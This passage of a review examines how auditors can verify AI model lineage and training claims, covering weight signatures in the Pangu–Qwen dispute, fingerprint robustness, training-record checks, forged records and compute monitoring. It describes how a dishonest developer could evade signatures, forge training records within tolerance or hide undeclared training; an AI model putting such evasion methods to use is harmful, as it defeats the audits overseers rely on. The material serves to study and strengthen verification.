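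For example, suppose the standard deviations in three successive layers are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in one model and 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 in another. After rescaling, the profiles are identical, so the correlation is 1. The method therefore still works if someone multiplies all of a copied model's weights by a constant. But two unrelated models would also score 1 if their standard deviations both rose at a constant rate with depth. Subtracting the mean removes a shared average, as it does for LayerNorm weights, but not a shared trend across layers.

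The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, and most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The signature also matched several models to their acknowledged sources, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had upcycled from one of its smaller models.

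This is stronger evidence than Ko first offered, because it includes both unrelated models and known descendants. But the typical scores of 0.3 to 0.7 show that models often have similar profiles without any copying, and scores within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, far too few to establish the low false positive rate that a public accusation needs.

HonestAGI soon added more evidence, which is preserved in *LLM Fingerprint*, sweetsky123's re-upload of its repository. Pangu's profiles also resembled Qwen's in the LayerNorm weights, the size of the activations, and the query, key and value biases, which are constants added to the outputs of the query, key and value matrices. Most open models no longer have these biases, but Qwen2.5 does. The group admitted that some other models overlapped in one or two types of matrix, but argued that Pangu had too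 many matches for coincidence.

The matches are not independent, so having many of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models with the same design and similar training settings may develop similar profiles in several types of weight at once. Huawei could have taken the decision to include the biases from Alibaba's published code without using its weights. The similar pattern of bias values across the layers is harder to explain this way, but HonestAGI did not measure how often independently trained models with such biases would share it.

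Another piece of evidence was a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes the notice and Huawei's reply. The notice shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's open-source code, but not that it used Qwen's weights. HonestAGI also reported messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu and said the accusation was true, but it acknowledged that it could not verify who they were.

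Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, the division responsible for Pangu, denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global reported in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code. Critics on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations were not enough to show that one model came from another. The Decoder noted in *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* that HonestAGI's original analysis had disappeared from GitHub but remained in a web archive. None of these reports mentions Huawei releasing training logs or checkpoints, and Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

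Later tests of the signature gave conflicting results about its reliability. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a benchmark of 149 models for testing lineage methods. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, reported that Yoon's method detected 99.2 per cent of the derived models in this benchmark at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. But they pointed out that the benchmark lacks some kinds of derived model, including enlarged ones, which are the kind HonestAGI accused Huawei of making. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that Yoon's method gave high scores even to models of independent origin.

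The dispute influenced how engineers present such evidence. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing lineage, says that people argued for days over a score of 0.927 until someone compared it with the scores for pairs of unrelated models. The tool therefore reports every score with the range for unrelated models. Nobody has publicly settled the accusation itself. In February 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin.

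### A stronger test for copied weights

Zhang and Goldstein's own method produces a p-value instead of a similarity score, and it can compare models with different tokenizers. Both disputes involved such models. Kim treated Solar Open's different tokenizer as evidence of independence, while HonestAGI suspected that Huawei had changed Pangu's tokenizer to hide the model's origin.

The method starts with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. It calculates the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, using the tokens both models share. If one model descends from the other, the embeddings need little rotation, apart from a possible reordering of positions. If the models started from independent random weights, every rotation should be equally likely.

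A rotation is a square matrix, and its trace is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For embeddings of length n, the trace is n when no rotation is needed and close to 0 for a random one. The researchers try to undo any reordering by choosing the order that gives the highest trace, c. There are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so they allow for that many attempts:

p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2).

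With n = 896, the natural logarithm of n! is about 5,200, so the result is significant only if c exceeds about 102. For a true descendant, c can be several hundred.

Zhang and Goldstein tested the method by discarding the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which n is 896, and training the model with a different tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the trace was 94.5, and the method found no connection with the original. After 3.3 billion tokens, the trace was 179.6 and p was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. A different tokenizer is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained a model from scratch, since the weights may still reveal the model's origin. But a test soon after the change could miss the connection.

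In a second experiment, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched even when their data was different, while models with different seeds showed no significant match even when their data was the same. Such a p-value, like the result of the independence test, would therefore be evidence only about a model's lineage, not about the data it was trained on.

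### Records, admissions and copying through outputs

Records and admissions did more than signatures to settle these disputes. Upstage's logs and Ko's apology ended the argument over Solar Open, while the argument over Pangu continued after a denial with no reported logs. However, both disputes began with a signature, and two cases are too few to show a general pattern. Interpreting a signature also depends on admissions. Sionic could interpret its correlation of 0.02 because INTELLECT-3's developer had said where that model came from, and Yoon and colleagues also relied on models acknowledged to be descendants of others.

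A model's answers can sometimes provide convincing evidence of its origin without access to its weights. Critics accused a group of Stanford students of presenting a copy of MiniCPM, a Chinese open model, as their own, Llama3-V. They asked about rare inscriptions on oracle bones, which carry some of the oldest known Chinese writing, and compared the answers with the corresponding modern characters. Shao and colleagues cite the case as a practical success for model fingerprinting. Few models would have learned to read such inscriptions by chance, so a match is much more informative than similar answers to ordinary questions. But a match alone cannot distinguish copied weights from training on the same data or on MiniCPM's answers.

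In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot faced an American allegation that it had distilled an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3. Distillation copies no weights, so a test for shared weights should find nothing even if the allegation is true. Moonshot's training data and Anthropic's records of who queried its models would be much more relevant.

A lineage test also can't show whether a model was trained on benchmark questions. HonestAGI mentions in its repository anonymous claims that Huawei's team had trained Pangu on test sets, but it left them out of its project's scope. Even proof that Pangu contained Qwen's weights would not have shown whether the claims were true, since Huawei could have added the questions during later training, or Alibaba could have included them earlier. An investigator with access to the training data could search it for the questions.

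## Tests of deliberate concealment and forgery

A developer who has made a false claim about training has a reason to alter the model until it passes the auditor's test. Most of the experiments so far measured survival of ordinary fine-tuning, which is weak evidence about resistance to deliberate alteration. Researchers who work with brain data have studied deliberate manipulation more directly and found that a small change can be enough.

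### Altered connectivity data

In *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023) simulated dishonest researchers trying to make their results look better. They took functional connectivity profiles of 245 people, built from 268 brain regions as in the experiment by Finn's group, and trained software to sort the people by diagnosis (schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, ADHD or none). It was right about 50 per cent of the time, barely better than the 48 per cent it would have achieved by always guessing the largest group. The researchers then altered every profile slightly to make the groups easier to separate. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent, although the altered profiles still correlated with the originals at 0.99.

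They repeated the exercise on 1,126 young people, whose sex the software had to predict, and accuracy rose from 79 to 100 per cent. This time they had strengthened a real signature, whereas in the first case they had created one where there was hardly any.

Such small changes are enough because they add up, just as weak connections add up to a reliable fingerprint. Suppose there are 400 independent connections, each with a standard deviation of 1. If someone shifts each one by 0.14 in a direction that depends on the person's group, the altered values still correlate with the originals at 0.99. But the 400 shifts add up to 56, while the total's standard deviation from chance variation is only 20, so the total identifies the right group more than 99 per cent of the time.

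*Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023), a companion paper, used four public datasets, including the one with the 1,126 young people. It also reports a correlation of 0.99 between the original and altered data. Other analyses gave the same results on both, so a colleague who reran the usual checks would probably not have noticed the changes.

Rosenblatt's group was free to change every profile in the dataset. They changed finished profiles rather than raw scans, and they think manipulating raw scans might work less well. They note that sharing data and code would not expose the fraud, because anyone who reran the code on the altered data would get the same impressive result. Tracking the data's history would help only if it began before the manipulation. They also suggest repeating the study on independent data. An auditor who accepts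 a model signature computed by the developer is open to the same kind of fraud, and should compute the signature from the weights instead.

### Forged brain signals

Some engineers want to replace passwords with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Few studies had seriously tested whether impostors could mimic these signals when *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Non-Invasive Brain Signals* (2019) called them "virtually impossible for an imposter to mimic". According to *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025), studies typically assume that impostors will present their own brainwaves without trying to imitate the real user's.

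*Review on EEG-Based Authentication Technology* describes an experiment in which a system accepted computer-generated EEG as a legitimate user's. The experimenters then made the system more robust by adding forgeries to its training data. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) explains that a forged signal only has to reproduce the features that the system extracts, so it doesn't need to be realistic.

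In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (2026) tested forgery on six public datasets. Their main system measures how the signals at about 30 electrodes vary together, a form of functional connectivity, and compares the result with a stored profile. They set its threshold to reject about one in ten genuine attempts. The simulated impostor altered another person's recording and learned only whether the system accepted it. The table gives the results of their main attack after 1,000 attempts per session.

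| What people did during the recording | Unaltered impostor recordings accepted | Altered recordings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 81–90% | 76–86% |
| Watched rapidly flashed images or letters | 10–11% | 14–16% |
| Imagined moving a hand | 0–7% | 0–5% |

The resting system failed even without forgery because a person's resting profile varied so much from moment to moment that it overlapped with other people's. Alterations only made acceptance less likely. The system also accepted 46 per cent of recordings made during a different task. The system based on imagined movement performed much better, though another method of attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time on one dataset, mostly because of six of the 20 people.

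An acceptance rate of 86 per cent would have looked like a highly successful attack without the rate for unaltered recordings as a comparison. Tests of disguised AI models also need a baseline. If a copied model still has a similarity of 0.8 to the original after its owner tries to hide its origin, the auditor has learned little unless unrelated models score well below 0.8.

EEG forgers alter the recording rather than the brain. People cannot readily redesign their own brain connectivity, so an examiner who attaches the electrodes and supervises the session removes most of the opportunity for forgery. *Threats and Mitigation Strategies for Electroencephalography-Based Person Authentication* (Unnisa, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends "liveness detection", or checking that the signal comes from a living person who is present. An AI developer, by contrast, controls every weight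 and can change the model itself. The auditor will then measure the altered connectivity quite accurately. The developer can also run any published test on the model in private, as often as it likes, before the audit.

### What a dishonest developer has to know

A developer could try to hide training it did not declare, fake training it declared but did not carry out, or deny using the weights of an earlier model (an ancestor).

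To hide undeclared training, the developer must know which signature the auditor associates with that training and roughly what scores honestly declared models get. Any score in that range will do. For example, a developer that had secretly used harmful examples would only have to lower its model's TRACE score into the range of harmless models. This is easier when the range is wider.

Imitation requires more knowledge, because the developer has to know what values the declared recipe normally produces, including their range across reruns, and match them on every measurement the auditor takes. If the auditor's reference models are public, the developer can measure these values directly. If they are private, it can estimate the values by training its own models with the declared recipe.

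A developer that wants to hide that its model was derived from another already has the original model's weights. It can therefore measure the similarity between the two models by any published method and check whether its changes have reduced it. For this check, the developer needs to know only the method and the threshold if the signature is based on weights, but if it is based on activity, the developer also needs to know the auditor's test inputs or something close to them. Most published experiments on evasion test attempts to hide a model's origin, because their designers want to protect owners against copying.

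### Ordinary changes and determined ones

Developers fine-tune, prune, merge and compress models for reasons unrelated to audits. Published fingerprints, including the functional network fingerprint of Liu and colleagues, often survive these changes, but some methods fail even without deliberate concealment. Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with versions that other researchers had cut down to 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights. The cosine similarity of the weights fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, about the level of unrelated models, while the trajectory fingerprint that Tang and colleagues developed still scored 0.88 or above.

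Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that tests of fingerprint robustness had mostly covered ordinary changes to a model rather than deliberate attacks. They attacked ten fingerprinting methods that identify a model by its answers to secret questions. Their attacker knew how each method worked but did not know the secret questions. For nine of the ten methods, at least 94 per cent of the questions no longer identified the model, which remained useful to its ordinary users. For the tenth, the figure was 65 per cent. These fingerprints rely on outputs, so the results do not apply directly to connectivity. But several of the methods had been presented as robust to fine-tuning or merging, and that robustness evidently did not protect them from a deliberate attack.

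There is good evidence that someone can change a model's score on an internal signature without changing what the model does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes work on CKA, the statistic behind REEF. Changing how a network represents a single input can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical sets of representations close to zero, even though the network still separates its classes as well as before. The same work shows that the CKA between layers can be set to values chosen in advance with almost no effect on behaviour. Lowering or raising CKA in this way could therefore help someone hide a model's ancestry or imitate another model.

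CKA is easy to manipulate because it gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted artificial data to resemble recordings from real brains. The adjusted data could reach a high CKA score while missing smaller patterns that carried information about the task. In the dataset used to compare CKA with angular Procrustes similarity, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse. An auditor could make imitation harder by choosing Procrustes, the stricter measure, although the experiment did not involve language models or a developer trying to pass an audit.

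A developer can also avoid copying weights by distilling another model. *AttnDiff* (2026) includes a test on FuseLLM-7B, which its makers built on Llama-2-7B and trained to match the output probabilities of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. The cosine similarity of its weights was above 0.999 with Llama-2, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and zero with MPT. The comparison correctly indicated that FuseLLM contains no weights from OpenLLaMA or MPT, but it did not detect that FuseLLM was trained to match their outputs.

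AttnDiff compares models by how their attention changes between pairs of texts with conflicting meanings. It gave FuseLLM a similarity of 0.80 with OpenLLaMA and 0.79 with MPT, two models used to teach it. But when Tang's group tested AttnDiff on seven families of models, unrelated pairs averaged 0.75. AttnDiff's developers had found scores below 0.23 for unrelated models in some of their tests. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a score of 0.80 is weak evidence that one model learned from another.

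### Where structural evidence resists tampering

Supporters of internal signatures often argue that these signatures are harder to tamper with than outputs. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes fingerprints based on weights, internal representations and behaviour, and describes those based on weights as giving strong signals of identity. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) likewise says that tests with full access to a model are reliable because its weights are stable.

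The argument is sound for identity, but an auditor can check identity without measuring connectivity. The auditor can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. A hash that matches the one from an earlier examination shows that the file is the same. The auditor still has to establish that the developer is running that file.

For lineage, the argument has some mathematical support. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) describes a signature unaffected by several disguises that leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Attention depends on the query and key matrices mainly through their product, X = W_Q W_Kᵀ. If a developer rewrites the two matrices so that the changes cancel out in the product, its singular values stay the same. Reordering the model's hidden dimensions also leaves the singular values unchanged.

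Other changes can move the singular values only so far:

|σᵢ(X + ΔX) − σᵢ(X)| ≤ ‖ΔX‖₂.

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value and ‖ΔX‖₂ is the largest factor by which the change ΔX stretches any input. If a singular value is 10 and ‖ΔX‖₂ is 0.1, the new value lies between 9.9 and 10.1. A developer therefore has to make large changes to the weights to change the signature much.

That is an obstacle for someone who copied a model to save the cost of training one. Zeng's group found that forcing a model's weights away from their original direction can quickly ruin it. However, the inequality does not guarantee that a large change will damage the model. Long further training moved CodeLlama's weights far from Llama-2's and made it better at programming. A copier with enough money could move the weights a long way and keep a capable model, although tests such as the trajectory fingerprint might still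 identify it as a copy.

The same mathematics gives much less protection to a signature of the training regime. Post-training often changes the weights only slightly, and a developer may need only another small change to hide the effect. Mixing ordinary text into the training data dilutes the readable traces of narrow fine-tuning, even when the developer is not trying to evade a test. The resilience of lineage tests is therefore not evidence that a developer would be unable to disguise its training methods.

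### Private test inputs

An auditor can make evasion harder by keeping the test inputs secret. This has more direct experimental support than any other defense against a dishonest developer.

Tang's group trained copies of Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to do well on ordinary text while losing their resemblance to the original models. The simulated evader knew exactly how the trajectory fingerprint worked but had to train on 200 texts of its own. The auditor's 200 texts were private and came from a different public collection. Throughout training, similarity on the auditor's texts stayed above the threshold of 0.5, even as similarity on the evader's texts fell quickly towards −1, the lowest possible value. Giving evasion more weight in training lowered similarity on the private texts only a little further and made the models perform much worse.

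AttnDiff reports a smaller test on one pair of Gemma-2 models. The evader saw between 12 and 48 of the auditor's 60 pairs of texts and had 96 training steps. Similarity on the known pairs fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when the evader knew 12 pairs, but only to 0.92 when it knew 48, perhaps because it had to spread the same amount of training over more pairs. Similarity on 60 new pairs never fell below 0.988. Recomputing the signature of a 7B model on new pairs takes about five minutes on one GPU, so an auditor can use new inputs for every audit.

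In this case, evasion did little harm to the model's performance. The model predicted the next token correctly 40 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent before the attack and 43 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The developers describe the experiment as a pilot that does not establish robustness to an evader with more resources. Unrelated models also scored highly in Tang's tests of AttnDiff, so a similarity score that stays high after an attack may not be evidence that two models are related.

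*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) studied a test based on a model's outputs and varied how much the evader knew about the test. An evader who knew the exact prompts and expected answers could escape detection completely. One who knew the method and the basic prompt did much worse, and one who knew only the general approach almost always failed.

These results all agree, but they cover very few models. In Tang's experiment, neither of the two models escaped detection. Even if each attempt had a 75 per cent chance of success, both would fail about one time in sixteen. The experiments also tested only attempts to hide a model's descent from an earlier one. They give no estimate of how often a developer could hide the kind of training it had used, so an auditor cannot yet say how much spoofing would reduce the sensitivity of a test for that training.

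Secret inputs also give power to whoever chooses them, whether an auditor or an accuser. SELF shows that someone can support a false accusation of copying by selecting inputs that make two unrelated models look alike under HuRef's second version. SELF avoids this problem by using only weights, but then the developer knows everything that goes into the test. It might be fairer for the developer to submit the hash of its final model first, and for a neutral party then to draw the inputs at random from an agreed collection. This would prevent the developer from adapting the model to those inputs and the accuser from picking convenient ones.

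Tapal and Bagley suggest something similar for EEG. The system would show a new sequence of images at each login, instead of the same images every time, and check that the brain responded at the right moments. An old recording could not match the new timing. They have not tested the idea.

### Other replies

Keeping reference banks private should help less than keeping inputs private. TRACE does not need references trained on the same questions as the suspect model, so a developer could probably train its own references for the same behaviour and get roughly the same prototypes as the auditor's. The experiments with private inputs did not test this.

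The value of using several signatures depends on how closely they are related. Suppose a spoofed model has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of three tests. If the chances are independent, it passes all three less than 3 per cent of the time. If one alteration defeats all three, it still passes 30 per cent of the time. There is some reason to expect shared failures, because when Rosenblatt's group altered brain profiles to suit one type of classifier, the other two types they tried also became much more accurate. Three similarity scores computed from the same activations could easily fail together, whereas a score based on weights and another based on activity are more likely to fail separately. More tests also produce more false alarms, so three independent tests that each flag 5 per cent of honest models would together flag about 14 per cent. No one in the experiments above trained a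 model to evade several internal signatures at once, so the benefit remains an estimate.

A developer can also commit to its checkpoints by depositing their hashes with a third party during training. It then cannot rewrite an early checkpoint after learning what the auditor will look for. As with Rosenblatt's remark about tracking data, this protects only what happened after the first deposit. A hash also does not show whether the deposited checkpoint came from honest training, so detecting a forged record would require a separate check.

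Auditors could also look for signs of evasion. Tapal and Bagley noticed that their most effective alterations gave the connectivity profile an unusual structure, which could in principle be detected, but they did not build a detector. A network trained alongside one of their forgers did little better than chance at recognising altered recordings (AUC between 0.50 and 0.60), although they argue that a separately trained detector might do better. Training on forgeries did help in the EEG experiment mentioned earlier. An auditor could likewise train models to evade a signature and use them to set the test's threshold, but the test would then be calibrated only for the kinds of evasion the auditor had thought of.

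The expense of evasion, or the damage it does to the model, may deter a developer even when evasion is possible, but how much depends on what the developer is hiding. Someone who copied a model to avoid paying for pre-training gains nothing from a disguise that costs as much as pre-training or ruins the model. A company that used a forbidden dataset in a short round of fine-tuning has a far more valuable model to protect and much less to hide. It might accept a small loss of performance, and the AttnDiff experiment suggests that, for some signatures, even a serious attempt at evasion may cause no greater loss.

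## Verification from training records

Training twice with the same recipe produces different models, which makes it hard to judge a training claim from the final weights. A developer can largely avoid this problem by saving checkpoints during training and recording the data used, in order. An auditor can then load a checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. Both runs start from the same weights and process the same data in the same order, so most of the variation between them disappears. The remaining differences come mainly from rounding in the hardware.

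### Repeating parts of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed this idea partly to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights but does not have the history that led to them. The trainer therefore saves the starting weights, regular checkpoints and a list of the examples in each batch. In its simplest form, training follows the rule

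W(new) = W(old) − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate and the gradient shows how the model's error on the current batch changes with each weight. The auditor picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, applies the rule to the recorded batches, and accepts a segment if the result is within a set tolerance of the saved checkpoint. By the analysis of Jia and colleagues, working backwards from the final weights to a plausible start takes at least as much computation as honest training.

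But researchers later forged records that pass such retraining checks. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) described this weakness as not yet fixed.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the method to claims about training data. These claims are harder to protect against forgery because a developer hiding forbidden data might pay more for a forgery than it costs to train a model, while a thief would gain little by doing so. Their protocol, proof-of-training-data, has the developer give the auditor the training data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.

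To check a segment, the auditor retrains from the checkpoint at its start, W₀, and compares the result, Ŵ, with the developer's checkpoint at its end, W₁:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / (average of ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ and ‖W₁ − W₀‖).

If both versions moved the weights by a distance of 10 and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 0.01. Dividing by the distance moved matters because a gap of 0.1 would be alarming in a segment that hardly changed the weights. Retraining is the most trustworthy check in the protocol, but it takes as much compute as the original segment, so the auditor can retrain only a few segments.

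### A cheaper check for every segment

For the other segments, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. They define its memorisation of a document as

average error on held-out documents − error on this document.

Memorisation is the model's error on held-out text minus its error on the document, so errors of 3.2 and 3.0 give a memorisation of 0.2. On average, memorisation of documents from an honestly reported segment is highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then fades. This pattern appeared in GPT-2 with 124 million weights and in Pythia models with up to a billion, and was clearer in the larger models. If 1 per cent of the data in every segment is tested, the new checks take about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training run.

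Like a signature check, this check looks for marks that training left in the weights, but the auditor uses the training record to decide which marks to look for. For example, the auditor tests whether checkpoint 7 has memorized the documents listed for segment 7 better than checkpoint 6 had. An auditor with only the final model can't make this comparison, because it requires both the list and the earlier checkpoint.

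The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The auditor calculates how much the memorisation of each held-out document rose during the segment, and finds the value that 10 per cent of them fall below. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, about 10 per cent of its documents would also fall below that value. If 6 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about 60 per cent of the segment's documents.

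These checks alone do not stop a developer from inventing convenient starting weights, or even declaring that the final weights were the random starting weights. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer combine hashes of all the training documents into a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps one document in the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the checkpoints no longer fit the declared order. The developer has to adopt this procedure before training begins.

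They tested the checks against four kinds of false record, using GPT-2 models.

| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| The start of one run joined to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints placed between real ones | No memorisation of the data declared for them |
| Declared data left out | Too many documents with little or no rise in memorisation |
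| Undeclared data added | An unusually large weight change, then a mismatch on retraining |

Added data matters most for claims that certain data was excluded from training, and the memorisation check cannot detect it because the auditor does not know which documents to test. In the experiments, the developer added either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent of computer code to one segment. Both additions made the weights move noticeably further, and retraining confirmed the mismatch. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected unless the auditor happened to retrain one of them. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

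It also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples and the developer cannot specify the data in advance. Signatures do not work well for this increasingly important stage of training either.

### Forgeries within the tolerance

Any retraining check must tolerate some numerical error, and a forger can try to exploit that tolerance. In data forging, a developer leaves the checkpoints unchanged but replaces a batch in the training record with other examples that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way, perhaps to deny having used a private document. Early work on such attacks seemed to show that nobody could ever establish what data a model was trained on.

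Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether the leftover error in a forged record could pass for rounding error. They trained four small networks, repeated every step ten times to measure the error in honest training, and forged batches with the published methods. When they replaced a whole batch, the forgery's error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two number formats and about 100 times in the third, bfloat16. An auditor who had measured the honest error would catch these forgeries easily.

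Replacing one example out of 100 in bfloat16 was much harder to detect. The error was sometimes about as large as the honest error and sometimes ten times larger. For language models, this is the most important result, because their developers often use bfloat16 and may want to hide a single document. The forger must succeed every time the document appears in training, but many documents appear only once or a few times in pre-training. However, the largest network tested had under six million weights, and Choi and colleagues' seed procedure should prevent such substitutions if the developer used it from the start.

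The error from repeating an honestly recorded step also depends on the hardware. For one network, repeating a step on the same type of GPU gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, while repeating it on a different type gave errors of up to 10⁻⁶. An auditor who set the tolerance using one type could reject an honest record from the other. Chen's group had the same problem when graphs built on different GPUs didn't match.

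Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured this variation in advance for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. They compare gradients instead of final weights, and look at how the differences are spread across many weights, because a single total distance can hide a large change to a few of them. They set the tolerance from honest repeats on ten GPUs. With the training settings fixed, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest cases.

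Su and colleagues then simulated a provider that knew the rules and altered selected predictions as much as the tolerance allowed. This attack got past proof-of-learning and the memorisation check in at least one setting each, while the model's benchmark scores hardly changed. It never succeeded against the new method, which required 14.3 per cent more computation. The researchers do not try to catch changes that leave the gradients within the normal range, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's stored state, so the result is not a general guarantee.

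### Recent record systems

Liu and Sharma combine a training record with a signature of the weights at every update. They multiply the weights by a set of fixed random directions, hash the results and add them to a signed chain. Suppose a row of weights is (3, 1, 2) and the direction is (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). The result is 1.44 + 0.60 + 1.28 = 3.32. Changing one weight changes this result. The developer could keep it at 3.32 by raising the first weight by 0.6 and lowering the second by 0.48, but with more directions, the developer would have to change more weights at once to keep every result the same. The signature therefore catches small, isolated changes, while occasional retraining is more likely to catch widespread ones. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. The practical version requires the auditor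 to trust that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the chain.

Every method that relies on retraining requires someone to see the developer's data and code. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes earlier systems of this kind. In one, the developer proves that committed weights came from training on a committed dataset, then answers auditors' later questions about either with further proofs. Such systems have been far too slow for large models. By one estimate, they require about 500,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

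*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that needs less computation. The developer publishes hashes of its dataset, starting weights and training procedure before the run, and hashes of selected intermediate results during it. Independent devices also hash the traffic between the computers, so that the developer cannot simply make up a run. The auditor later picks random steps. The developer repeats them privately and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the calculation agree with the hashes. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a calculation are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks all miss the errors is about 10⁻²⁰ (0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵).

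The developer could prove how much computing power it used, that the run had no reinforcement-learning phase, or that a public classifier flagged less than a certain share of the data. The data, weights and architecture would stay secret, apart from the number of layers and the approximate size.

The design is projected to add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the chips would have to perform every calculation in a reproducible order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. One is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the step that computes the gradients, for a network with even a million weights. The design covers only dense pre-training in one data centre, so it would not yet work for mixture-of-experts models, such as Solar Open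 and Pangu Pro MoE, or for post-training by reinforcement learning.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a much simpler system on networks with up to 500,000 weights. The trainer deposits hashes of its checkpoints after each pass through the data. The auditor trains a reference model with the same recipe, checks whether the trainer's reported gradient statistics look similar to the reference model's, and retrains ten randomly chosen segments.

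The experiment allows a direct comparison between recognising normal training and repeating it. Some simulated cheats stopped training early and filled the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of their earlier statistics. No statistical detector could tell these records from honest ones (the AUC was at most 0.56). Retraining could, because the committed weights did not move as they should have. If a share s of a run is fabricated and the auditor retrains k segments, the probability of missing the fraud is at most about

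(1 − s)ᵏ.

With ten segments, this is 35 per cent when a tenth of the run is fabricated and 3 per cent when three-tenths are. The measured rates roughly matched, at 31 to 49 per cent and 2 to 4 per cent. Retraining alone did as well as or slightly better than the whole system on all three types of network.

Random checks are much less likely to catch small violations. By the formula, an auditor needs to check 29 segments to catch 95 per cent of runs that are one-tenth fabricated, but about 3,000 to catch the same share of runs that are one-thousandth fabricated. Verifying one submission with SciCheck also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training, mostly because of the reference run. The retraining itself took less than 1.5 seconds.

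### Training outside the record

An accurate training record can still be incomplete. The developer may have already trained the weights it presents as the starting point, or it may fine-tune the final checkpoint afterwards on data it does not want to declare. It may also train another model alongside the declared run and use that model's answers as training data, or release the other model instead.

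Monitoring of computing hardware aims to close this gap by making every large run leave a trace. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random times, and that the developer explain each hash with a valid training record. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and governments would track sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. If a company owns 100,000 chips, about 3,000 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run the size of Google's PaLM within 30 days. Smaller runs are harder to catch, because at the assumed rate of one hash per chip every ten days, fine-tuning on eight chips for ten hours would leave no hash about 72 per cent of the time. The scheme would also miss older chips that lack the necessary security features. *A System Overview for Near-Term,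 Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres. Devices on the network cables would hash all traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, and a sealed facility would repeat random samples of the work. Inspectors could also fill the servers' memory with random data to show that no room remained for a hidden job. Training is harder to monitor this way than ordinary use of a model, because the monitored group might have to include the whole training cluster.

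### Records and signatures compared

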